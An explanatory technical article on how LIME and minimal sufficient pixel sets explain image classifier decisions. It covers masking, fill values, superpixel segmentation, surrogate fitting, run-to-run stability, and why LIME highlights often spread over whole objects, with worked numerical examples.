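# LIME and minimal sufficient pixel sets: what highlighted pixels tell a user about an image classifier, and what they omit

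## Explaining a classification by hiding parts of the picture

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains why an image classifier gave a particular picture its label by highlighting the parts that raised the score for that label. A minimal sufficient pixel set is another way to explain the same decision. The classifier still gives the original label when everything outside the set is hidden, but not when any of the set is hidden too. Both explanations appear on screen as a picture with some pixels highlighted, so a user can easily mistake one for the other. Both also come from hiding parts of the picture, running the classifier again and seeing what changes.

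### What a classifier takes in and puts out

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A common input size is 224 by 224, which makes 50,176 pixels and about 150,000 numbers. The list of classes comes from the training data. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes in its standard version, including more than a hundred breeds of dog.

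The network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class from the pixel values. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is meaningful mainly in comparison with the other logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities therefore add up to one, and a class whose logit is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, called the top class, as its answer. The probability it assigns to a class is its confidence in that class. In this technical sense, a confidence of 0.8 does not mean that the classifier is right eight times out of ten.

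Because the probabilities must add up to one, the confidence in a class can rise when another class's logit falls, even if the class's own logit stays the same. An ordinary classifier also returns a full set of probabilities and a top class for any image, even a plain grey rectangle. The top class need not be very probable. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network's top class was wrong: it assigned 0.32 to "electric guitar", 0.24 to "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 to "Labrador".

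### Explaining one decision from the outside

That output doesn't show why the classifier chose the top class. The network's internal weights don't help much either, since there are millions of them and few mean anything individually. Users often cannot inspect them at all. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, point out that many networks, particularly in healthcare, are proprietary and need not disclose anything beyond the top class. A black-box explanation can work within these limits because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, whereas a white-box method also has access to the layers in between.

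LIME and the methods for finding sufficient sets all treat the classifier as a black box, and each explanation covers a single decision. An explanation of how the classifier labeled one photograph of a dog doesn't show what it relies on in the next photograph of the same kind of dog. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to use it at all. To help users decide whether to trust the model, they propose explaining its predictions for several well-chosen pictures.

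Chockler and colleagues note that there is no agreed definition of an explanation for image classifiers. They think a good explanation reveals the information the model uses, even if that information makes no sense to a person. On this view, a highlighted patch of carpet can be an excellent explanation if the model relied on the carpet to make a bad decision.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) traced 26 explanation methods, including LIME, to the idea of explaining a model by removing parts of its input. They connect this idea with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases agree in every circumstance but one, and the effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Epidemiologists rarely find two such cases, but anyone can make them with an image classifier, because its weights are fixed, the same input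 gives the same output, and covering part of a copy of the picture takes only a moment.

A picture cut into 50 parts has over a thousand trillion combinations of hidden and visible parts. Nobody can test them all, so every method tests a selection and summarises the results. Covert and colleagues describe each method by three choices: how to remove a part, which output to measure, and how to summarise the effect. LIME and a search for a sufficient set can remove parts in exactly the same way, but they differ in the other two choices. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to pictures, measures the probability of a class and gives every part a weight. The search for a sufficient set, in its simplest form, checks only whether the top class stays the same, and its summary is a set of pixels.

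### A dog, a mask and a fill value

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduces the subject with a photograph of a dog held by its owner. Covering the owner and running the classifier again shows how far the label depended on a person being in the picture, and covering the snout shows how far it depended on the snout.

LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, groups of pixels that it hides or shows as one unit, because single pixels are too numerous to test and matter too little one at a time. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes superpixels as coherent regions of similar colour, texture or position, a few hundred in place of many thousands of pixels. In the dog photograph, one superpixel might be an ear and another a stretch of the owner's sleeve. But the program that draws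 the borders compares colours and positions without identifying objects, so it may put a pale paw and part of a pale sleeve in the same superpixel, and LIME then cannot test them separately. LIME does not refine the borders afterwards, as Chockler and colleagues observe, so a crude division brings irrelevant pixels into the explanation.

A mask records which parts of a picture are visible and which are hidden. For a picture with 60 superpixels, it is a list of 60 ones and zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues use a one for a visible superpixel, while *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses a one for a hidden superpixel.

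Hiding part of a text is simple because words can be deleted. The blog post *LIME*, from April 2016, drops a word or two from the sentence "I hate this movie" and runs the classifier on the rest. Most image networks need a number at every position of the grid, so hidden pixels have to be replaced with something, called the fill value. This can be black, grey, random noise or a blurred copy of the region. According to Lindl and colleagues, LIME's default is the mean colour of the superpixel.

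None of these truly removes part of the picture. Jain and colleagues blacked out squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle, which it resembled. Similar errors can occur in medical imaging, where more is at stake. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions while leaving the tumour in view changed the label to "healthy".

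The mean colour has the opposite weakness. If the dog's flank is an even gold, covering it with its mean colour hides almost nothing. Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel. They attribute such failures to fills that resemble the original and to outlines that still reveal the object. They instead used a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. This worked on the band-aid, but such a model can also restore the hidden object. Theirs repainted three rose hips it was supposed to remove, using traces left at the edge of the mask, until they made the mask slightly larger.

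So "the dog's head is enough" means "the dog's head on a grey background is enough", and a different background may give a different result. Jain and colleagues left regions out altogether by using a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a set of patches and can run with some of them missing. This requires changing the network's computation, which a user with only black-box access cannot do.

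### Four questions about the same masked pictures

Once there is a stock of masked pictures with the classifier's output for each, a user can put several questions to it:

- Which parts raise the score for the class?
- Which parts are enough for the class by themselves?
- Which parts can the decision not do without?
- Which parts count in favour of some other class?

These are four different questions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a classifier labels the photograph "Labrador", and the runner-up is "sweatshirt", after the owner's clothing. For simplicity, the head, the body, the paws and the owner count as one part each, and hidden parts are replaced with grey.

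| Visible parts | Confidence in "Labrador" | Confidence in "sweatshirt" | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.80 | 0.10 | Labrador |
| All but the head | 0.55 | 0.20 | Labrador |
| All but the body | 0.62 | 0.17 | Labrador |
| All but the paws | 0.74 | 0.12 | Labrador |
| All but the owner | 0.88 | 0.01 | Labrador |
| All but the head and the body | 0.08 | 0.51 | sweatshirt |
| Head alone | 0.60 | 0.01 | Labrador |
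| Body alone | 0.41 | 0.02 | Labrador |
| Paws alone | 0.09 | 0.02 | bath towel |

Hiding the head, body or paws lowers the score for "Labrador", so all three raise it, and a display of everything that raises the score would highlight the whole dog. The head alone is enough for the label, and so is the body alone, but the paws raise the score only a little and are far from enough. The head and body do not overlap, so a user who sees only one of them gets a correct but incomplete explanation.

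Neither the head nor the body is necessary for this label. The top class stays the same when either one is hidden and changes only when both are. A part of the picture can therefore be sufficient for a label without being necessary for it.

Hiding the owner raises the confidence in "Labrador" from 0.80 to 0.88, so an explanation of "Labrador" would mark the owner, if at all, as a part that lowers the score. It would not show that the score for "sweatshirt" depends on the owner's clothing. To learn that, the user has to request an explanation of "sweatshirt" specifically.

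Real classifiers behave this way too. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) describe a picture of a colobus monkey. When the pixels around its muzzle were hidden, ResNet-50 changed its label to "guenon", another monkey. The classifier needed those pixels to identify the kind of monkey, but the rest of the picture was still enough for it to choose a monkey label.

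### Where the methods come from

Research on sufficiency comes partly from logic. Early work such as *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the idea with college admissions. Greg passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam together with either the earlier application or the work experience is enough to admit him, so only the exam is indispensable. Such sets are easy to find for a rule this short, but Kelly and Chockler explain that computing them efficiently relies on assumptions about the model that image classifiers do not satisfy.

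This approach also draws on the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern applied the theory to pictures in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024), and Chockler and colleagues used the theory to build ReX, a tool that looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the label when all the other pixels are replaced with a chosen fill value. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies the definition to medical imaging.

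*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) takes a more direct approach, cutting each picture into 49 square patches and searching through combinations of them. In a photograph of a goldfinch, the search found three different regions that the classifier confidently labels "goldfinch" when each is shown alone. A region has to reach 90 per cent of the classifier's confidence for the whole picture, which is a stricter standard than keeping the same top class. In the invented table that threshold would be 0.72, and neither the dog's head nor its body would reach it alone.

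LIME estimates which parts of a picture raise the classifier's score. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016, for text as well as pictures. It hides random superpixels many times, fits a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities, and highlights the superpixels with positive weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also noted that a list of present and absent superpixels cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because that model responds to the tone of the whole picture. A search for a sufficient set would do little better. It might well find that one small brown patch is enough for "retro", which would leave the user wondering what in the patch mattered.

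## How LIME gives each part of a picture a weight

For one picture and one class, LIME replaces the classifier with a sum. Every superpixel has a number, its LIME weight. Adding the weights of the visible superpixels to a constant gives an estimate of the probability that the classifier would assign to the class if only those superpixels were visible. This sum is the surrogate model. For a mask z, with a one for each visible superpixel and a zero for each hidden one, it is

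g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where w₁ is the weight of superpixel 1, w₂ the weight of superpixel 2, and so on. The constant w₀, called the intercept, is the estimate for a picture with everything hidden. Neural networks do not work like this, so the estimate is usually off. LIME looks for the weights that make it least wrong on a sample of masked pictures.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues state the method in a more general form that does not require a sum. The explanation is the model g, from some family of simple models, that minimises

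L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score for the class, and L measures how poorly g approximates f on masked versions of the picture. The proximity measure π makes errors count more when the masked picture is closer to the original. Ω penalizes complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum. Nobody can take in hundreds of weights at once, so Ribeiro and colleagues accept a worse approximation to get a shorter explanation.

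For L they use the weighted squared error:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over all sampled masks, and f(z) is the classifier's score for the picture that mask z produces. To explain several classes, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each.

The proximity measure is why LIME's name includes the word "local". Even if a network's score depends on its input in a complicated way, the score may change almost linearly when one picture changes a little, just as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight.

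### The steps for a picture

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the LIME software does with a picture unless the user changes the settings:

1. The quickshift algorithm divides the picture into superpixels. It treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and groups points that cluster together. The photographs in their experiments had about 60 superpixels on average.
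2. LIME draws about 1,000 random masks. In each mask, every superpixel has a probability of 1/2 of staying visible, independently of the others. The superpixel's mean colour replaces whatever is hidden.
3. The classifier runs on every masked picture, and LIME records the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Each masked picture receives a proximity weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the more of the picture is visible.
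5. A weighted linear regression finds the intercept and the LIME weights.
6. The display highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. Users can also have the largest negative ones marked in another colour.

Hiding half of the picture at a time can reveal evidence that hiding one superpixel would miss. A picture often contains more evidence than the label requires, so hiding one part may leave the label unchanged, as with the dog's head or body in the invented example. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same problem in text classifiers that used at most ten words per review. LIME found over 90 per cent of the words that a decision tree had used. Removing words one after another found far fewer, because removing a single word often had no effect.

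The default proximity weight depends only on the share of superpixels that remain visible. LIME takes the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, which works out as D = 1 − √(visible share), and sets

π = exp(−D² / (2 × 0.25²))

The 0.25 is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the proximity weight falls with distance. A picture with 90 per cent of its superpixels visible gets a weight of 0.98, one with half visible gets 0.50, and one with a tenth visible gets 0.02.

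The proximity weight strongly favours nearly complete pictures, but the random draw hardly ever produces one. With 60 superpixels, more than 95 per cent of the masks hide between 22 and 38 of them, and in that range the weight only varies between 0.72 and 0.29. A thousand masks will probably include none that leaves three quarters of the superpixels visible. With the default settings, LIME therefore mostly describes how the classifier responds to pictures with about half their content missing. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue in *GLIME* that no weighting can make an explanation local if the samples are far from the picture.

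LIME uses ridge regression by default, which adds the sum of the squared LIME weights to the error and so shrinks them all slightly towards zero. This effect is small with 1,000 masks and at most about 100 superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

The method in the 2016 paper differs from these defaults at almost every step:

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues | Defaults in Garreau and Mardaoui |
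|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Masks | a random number of superpixels stays visible, every number being equally likely | each superpixel stays visible with probability 1/2 |
| Fill value | grey | mean colour of the superpixel |
| Distance | L2 (ordinary straight-line distance) | cosine |
| Regression | K-LASSO, with K = 10 | ridge |
| Display | superpixels with positive weight among the ten | top five positive superpixels |

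K-LASSO first selects K superpixels with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. It then discards the other superpixels and fits the K weights again by ordinary least squares, without the penalty. The difference in masks also affects the weights. Under the 2016 rule, nearly complete pictures are as common in the sample as half-hidden ones, so the proximity weighting has many pictures close to the original to count more heavily. Two people who report "LIME weights" for the same picture and classifier may therefore have measured different things.

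### A fit by hand

Suppose an image has only two superpixels, A and B, and therefore four possible masks. The classifier gives the class a score of 0.1 when both superpixels are hidden, 0.5 when only A is visible, 0.3 when only B is visible and 0.9 when both are visible. For simplicity, the fit gives all four masks the same proximity weight and omits the ridge penalty.

In this balanced case, the weight that minimises the squared error is the average score with the superpixel visible minus the average score with it hidden. With A visible, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. With A hidden, they are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2. The weight of A is therefore 0.5. For B, the averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so its weight is 0.3. The mean of all four scores is 0.45, and since each superpixel is visible half the time, the intercept is 0.45 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.05.

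| Visible | Classifier's score | Surrogate's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |

The surrogate gives the full picture 0.85, but the classifier gives it 0.9. The error comes from an interaction between the two superpixels. A adds 0.4 to the score when B is hidden and 0.6 when B is visible, so the two together contribute 0.2 more than they do separately. The surrogate is a sum with no term for the pair, so the regression can only average the two effects of A, which gives 0.5, and leave an error of 0.05 on each of the four masks. A classifier with no interaction, whose true scores were 0.05, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.85, would get the same LIME weights.

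With the default proximity weights instead of equal ones, the full picture has a weight of 1, the two pictures with one visible superpixel have 0.50 each, and the picture with nothing visible has 0.0003. That last picture has almost no effect on the fit, which passes through the other three. A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, the amounts by which the score falls when each is hidden from the full picture. The intercept becomes −0.1, an impossible probability, because nothing keeps a linear surrogate between 0 and 1. With 60 superpixels, the proximity weights of the sampled masks differ far less, and the result is closer to the equal-weight average.

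### What the weights approach with many masks

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out which values the LIME weights approach as the number of masks grows. Their general formula holds for any kernel width but is hard to interpret. It becomes simple when the width is very large, so that all masks count equally:

weight of a superpixel = 2 × (mean score with the superpixel visible − mean score over all masks)

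The formula includes a 2 because the superpixel is visible in half of the masks, so the overall mean lies halfway between the mean with the superpixel visible and the mean with it hidden. Doubling the gap between the visible mean and the overall mean gives the full difference. For A in the example, 2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.5, as before.

The weights are also linear in the model. If one score is the sum of two others, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs. Similarly, the explanation for the average output of several networks is the average of their explanations. A score that never changes gets a weight of zero everywhere, and the probabilities of all classes always add up to one. For any superpixel, the weights for all the classes must therefore add up to zero, so a superpixel with a positive weight for "Labrador" has a negative weight for at least one other class. Softmax is not linear, however,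 so the weights for the probabilities cannot be calculated from the weights for the logits in this way.

For some simple models, Garreau and Mardaoui could write the weights down exactly. One is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The weight of a superpixel is then the sum, over its pixels, of

coefficient × (pixel value − fill value)

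This holds for any kernel width, and the surrogate reproduces the model exactly. The weight depends on the model, the picture and the fill value. Garreau and Mardaoui tested a linear model, whose largest coefficients were in the lower right corner, on a picture of a handwritten digit. LIME gave a superpixel in that corner a weight of zero because its pixels were already black, the same as the fill.

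The other case is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, hiding any part of the shape makes the detector return 0. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0, as a user would want. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets a weight of only about 1/2^(p−1). The detector returns 1 only when all p are visible, which happens in 1/2^p of all masks and 2/2^p of the masks that show a given one of the p. The formula for equal proximity weights then gives 2 × (2/2^p − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1).

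The same arithmetic shows how poorly the surrogate fits the scores. Its estimate for the full picture, where the true score is always 1, is (p + 1)/2^p. Its R², the share of the scores' variation that it reproduces, is p/(2^p − 1).

| Superpixels the shape covers | LIME weight of each | Surrogate's estimate for the full picture | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
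| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the detector requires all ten superpixels, yet each has a weight of 0.002. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the weight halves even if only a tiny corner of the shape crosses into another superpixel. Five runs on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks each, agreed with their prediction. A real classifier is seldom as strict as this detector, but whenever its score depends on several parts being visible together, the weights of those parts shrink to some degree.

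### The link with gradients

The formula for linear models suggests a way to approximate LIME without masks, if one has access to the network's internals. The gradient of the score at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel's value changes. The integrated gradients method averages this rate along a straight path from the filled-in picture to the original, then multiplies the average by the pixel's original value minus its fill value. This treats the network as a linear model with the averaged gradients as coefficients, so adding up the results over a superpixel should give roughly its LIME weight.

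Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 pictures per data set by comparing the top five positive superpixels from both methods. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On ImageNet photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five. Random choice would give about 0.05, so the methods clearly agree more than chance would explain.

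The network with 0.99 was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 35 per cent, so the close match is weak evidence about the networks people want to explain. Even where the sets overlapped, the weights were quite different. The link disappears for models that change in jumps, such as random forests, because their gradient is zero everywhere. It still gives a sense of what LIME computes, which is something like the total effect of a superpixel's pixels on the score as the picture changes from the fill to the original.

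### What a positive weight means

A positive LIME weight means that the classifier gave the class a higher average probability across the sampled masks when the superpixel was visible than when the fill value covered it. The average counts each mask according to its proximity weight, and the regression corrects for chance differences in which other superpixels were visible. The LIME weight applies only to one picture, one class, one division into superpixels and one fill value.

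A superpixel's weight describes its average effect on the score, which may differ from its effect in the complete picture. Suppose a picture has two superpixels, A and B, and the score is 0.1 with neither visible, 0.7 with only A, 0.6 with only B and 0.5 with both. With equal proximity weights, A gets a weight of 0.25 because it raises the score by 0.6 when B is hidden. But hiding A from the complete picture would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.6.

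The display also omits the size of the weights. It highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive weights, whether those weights are 0.3 or 0.003, so a user who sees only the highlighted picture cannot tell the difference. Small weights are the most likely to be due to chance.

### When a second run gives different weights

LIME's masks are random, so two runs on the same picture give somewhat different weights. For masks with equal proximity weights, the standard error of a LIME weight is about 2s/√n, where n is the number of masks and s is the typical size of the surrogate's errors. With 1,000 masks and errors of about 0.2, the standard error is roughly 0.013. A superpixel weight of 0.2 is much larger than this, but two superpixels with weights of 0.02 and 0.03 could easily swap places in the next run, and one might drop out of the top five.

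Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights stabilize if the number of masks is large enough. Their guarantee doesn't help in practice, because the required number of masks grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with exp(4/width²). With 60 superpixels and a width of 0.25, that is more than 10^40 masks. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the bound as poor in such cases. LIME's stability in practice has to be measured by experiment, and it depends heavily on the settings.

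Tan and colleagues found that LIME's results varied greatly from run to run. They ran it with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, using the network ResNet18. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 masks, the top 20 superpixels from different runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, so two runs typically shared 11 or 12 of the 20. The surrogate's R² was close to zero.

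Tan and colleagues attribute this to proximity weights that were far too small. With 20 superpixels, a mask that hides half of them gets a proximity weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a mask that hides only one gets about 10⁻⁷. The squared errors then have almost no effect compared with the ridge penalty, which pushes all the LIME weights towards zero and makes their order largely random. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, removing the proximity weights altogether made LIME more stable at small widths, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected them to make it fairly robust to sampling noise.

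But Tan and colleagues used a width of 0.25 with the L2 distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues recommend for images. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, the same width gives a half-hidden picture a proximity weight of 0.50. The finding is best read as a warning about mismatched settings. DEEL-AI, which publishes its own version of LIME, gives a similar warning in its documentation that the width has to suit the size of the input, or all the similarities end up close to zero. Its default is a Euclidean distance with a width of 45.

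The segmentation also affects how much explanations vary between runs. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on scanned documents, using a Euclidean distance with a width of 1. The rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with quickshift and 0.79 with SLIC, another segmentation algorithm. The two studies used different measures, networks and pictures, so their figures cannot be compared directly. A user can check how stable a particular explanation is by running LIME a few more times with different seeds.

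A stable explanation can still be uninformative. Tan and colleagues propose drawing the masks in proportion to their proximity weights, so that every sampled mask counts equally. With 1,024 masks and a width of 0.25, this variant reached a Jaccard index of 0.998. But by their formula, each superpixel then has only about a one in nine million chance of being hidden, so practically all the masked pictures would be identical to the original. An explanation based on identical pictures comes out the same every time because it contains no information. At a width of 0.5, where the chance of hiding a superpixel is nearly 2 per cent, the index was 0.772.

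### How much of the score the surrogate captures

More masks reduce the differences between runs, but they do not make the surrogate better at imitating the classifier. The classifier always gives the same score to the same masked picture, so the regression has no measurement noise. Apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty and the random choice of masks, the surrogate's error comes from interactions between superpixels. R² therefore shows how well a sum of superpixel weights can describe the classifier's behaviour on the masked pictures. It is 0.97 in the example with A and B, where the interaction of 0.2 causes little error, but 0.16 for the detector that needs five superpixels.

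Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured R² for each picture. Their networks predicted how authentic people would find AI-generated images, so LIME explained a rating instead of a class probability, but the fit works the same way. They used 1,200 masks per picture and kept each superpixel visible with probability 0.7, so the masked pictures stayed closer to the original than they would with LIME's default. The average R² ranged from 0.44 for EfficientNetB3 to 0.60 for VGG16, and R² for individual pictures ranged from 0.205 to 0.820.

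Re Depaolini and Hasson are stricter than most users of LIME. They argue that if the surrogate approximates the network poorly, its weights do not reliably summarise what the network does, and nobody should treat them as explanations. There is no agreed threshold for "poorly", but at an R² of 0.2 the weights do not account for four fifths of the variation in the score, and it would be rash to base a decision about the model on them.

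LIME can return nearly the same weights on every run and still miss most of what the classifier does. In the experiments by Telnoff and colleagues, SLIC gave much more consistent rankings than quickshift but a poorer fit, with an R² of 0.22 against 0.39.

A fairly good fit also does not guarantee that another method will highlight the same places. Re Depaolini and Hasson also explained an ensemble, which averages the predictions of 60 networks. LIME's surrogate had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with maps they made by hiding one small square at a time. They concluded that LIME could not replace the slower method for this ensemble. Hiding a single square from a complete picture measures a different effect from hiding 30 per cent of the superpixels at random, so the disagreement does not prove that LIME was wrong.

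When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they noted that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even for images close to the original picture. They suggested estimating the fit and showing it to the user. The LIME software returns an R² with each explanation, but the usual display shows only the highlighted superpixels, which look the same at an R² of 0.2 as at 0.8.

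## Why LIME often highlights the whole object

LIME's highlighted area often covers most of an animal or object, even when a small part would be enough for the classifier to assign the same label. The classifier may use the whole object, but the highlight can also spread because of how LIME divides the picture, averages over masks, chooses what to display and fills in hidden regions. Several of these causes can act at once, and the display doesn't show which ones are responsible.

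This tendency has many exceptions. LIME's default display shows five superpixels, which cover about 8 per cent of a picture divided into 60 equal ones, so it cannot mark the whole of a dog that fills half the frame. LIME can mark the whole dog when the dog is small, the superpixels are large, or the user asks for every positive superpixel. In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Visual Explainability Methods for Image Classification*, Keak (2026) ran LIME on a ResNet-18 network with about 100 segments per picture. On a Siamese cat, the two segments with the highest weights were at the eyes. For "dining table", the top five all lay on the chairs around the table, and for "valley" the top segments were scattered across the landscape. LIME can also mark the background, as in an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues where it highlighted the snow behind a husky.

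### One weight colours the whole superpixel

If a classifier responds only to a dog's eye, and the eye shares a superpixel with the cheek and the ear, LIME highlights all three, no matter how many masks it uses. The display colours the whole superpixel even when it contains very little of what matters, such as a sliver of the shape in the detector that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed.

The number of segments changed what LIME highlighted in Keak's photograph of a golden retriever on a road. With 30 segments, some contained both dog and road, so LIME highlighted the road too. With 100, the ears, eyes and mouth were in separate segments. With 200, the top five segments were so small that Keak found them hard to connect with a golden retriever. Keak settled on 100 because it consistently gave recognisable parts, a criterion that depends more on the viewer than on the network.

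This problem especially affects plain objects, because quickshift groups pixels of similar colour. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) shows a sharply outlined skin lesion that LIME divided into only two superpixels, while it divided the rest of the picture into much smaller ones. LIME could therefore highlight one of those two pieces or the whole lesion, but no smaller part. The LIMEcraft tool lets the user outline the lesion and choose how many superpixels to make inside and outside the outline.

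Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, 2019) measured how much segmentation affects LIME's explanations. They trained a ResNet-50 network to recognise malaria-infected cells in blood smears. They then compared LIME's top superpixel with an area a person had marked as relevant, for 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.52 with LIME's default quickshift settings and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, a method that produces compact superpixels of similar size.

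The network and the cells were the same throughout, so the segmentation accounts for the difference. But Schallner and colleagues had tuned Compact-Watershed to maximise this overlap. When they tuned quickshift too, its overlap reached 0.89, closing most of the gap to 0.98. The tuning favoured segments that matched the area a person would consider relevant, so the high overlap is poor evidence that the network relied on that area.

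### Averaging rewards every part that sometimes helps

LIME can highlight a whole animal even if the superpixels separate its parts exactly. Suppose a detector gives a picture a score of 1 if a dog's head is visible, or if its body and tail are both visible, and 0 otherwise. The picture has four superpixels: head, body, tail and background.

Head, body and tail can be visible or hidden in eight combinations. The detector fires in the four that include the head and in the one that shows only the body and tail, so its average score over all eight is 5/8. When all masks count equally, a superpixel's weight is twice the difference between the average score with it visible and the overall average.

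| Superpixel | Average score when visible | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 2 × (1 − 5/8) = 3/4 |
| Body | 3/4 | 2 × (3/4 − 5/8) = 1/4 |
| Tail | 3/4 | 2 × (3/4 − 5/8) = 1/4 |
| Background | 5/8 | 2 × (5/8 − 5/8) = 0 |

If LIME displays the superpixels with positive weights, it marks the whole dog, although the head alone is enough for the classification. The weights for the body and tail are correct as averages, since each part helps when the head is hidden and the other part is visible. Checking the surrogate's fit would raise little suspicion, because its R² of 0.73 is higher than surrogates reach for many real networks. However, the surrogate's estimate for the complete picture is 1.25, which is impossible.

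If only one part of the complete picture were hidden at a time, the head, body and tail would each appear not to matter, because the detector still fires when any one of them is missing. LIME finds all three because it hides about half of the picture at once, but averaging over these half-hidden pictures also extends the highlight over the whole animal.

The segmentation can make this worse. Suppose it cuts the head in two, and the detector needs both halves to recognise a head. Each half then has a weight of 3/8, as do the body and the tail. The detector still recognises a dog from its head alone, but the head's segments no longer have higher weights than the body and the tail.

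### The display has places to fill

LIME's default display highlights five superpixels even if only one matters. The other four may be parts of the object that raise the score slightly, or background superpixels whose weights are positive by chance.

Suppose the dog detector's picture has 60 superpixels, one each for the head, body and tail and 57 for the background. With 1,000 equally weighted masks, the standard error of a LIME weight is about 0.016. The background weights have a true value of zero, but the largest of them will typically come out at about 0.03 or 0.04 by chance. The display would therefore show the head at 0.75, the body and tail at 0.25 each, and two pieces of background at about 0.03, all in the same colour.

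A threshold removes some of the extra segments. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) shows at most three segments, and only those whose weight exceeds the average by more than 1.5 standard deviations. For the dog detector, the cut-off is about 0.18. The two pieces of background would disappear, but the body and tail would stay, because their positive weights come from the averaging and not from chance.

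The number of weights displayed can also change what a user concludes about a real picture. In Keak's dining-table example, the five largest positive weights suggested that the network used only the chairs. A display of the ten largest weights, positive or negative, also included the table's corners and edges.

### A flat background may hardly change

Filling an even surface with its mean colour barely changes it, so a patch of blue sky gets a LIME weight close to zero even if the classifier relies on it. Backgrounds in photographs are often smoother than the objects in front of them, especially when out of focus. Filling with the mean colour therefore tends to shift the highlight towards the object.

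The problem also affects regions that vary in colour. For example, a linear model might score "sky" by the average amount of blue in the picture. Replacing any superpixel with its mean colour leaves that average unchanged, whether the superpixel shows clear sky or broken cloud. Every superpixel therefore gets a weight of zero, although the model uses only colour. With a black fill, each sky superpixel would get a weight proportional to the blue it contains.

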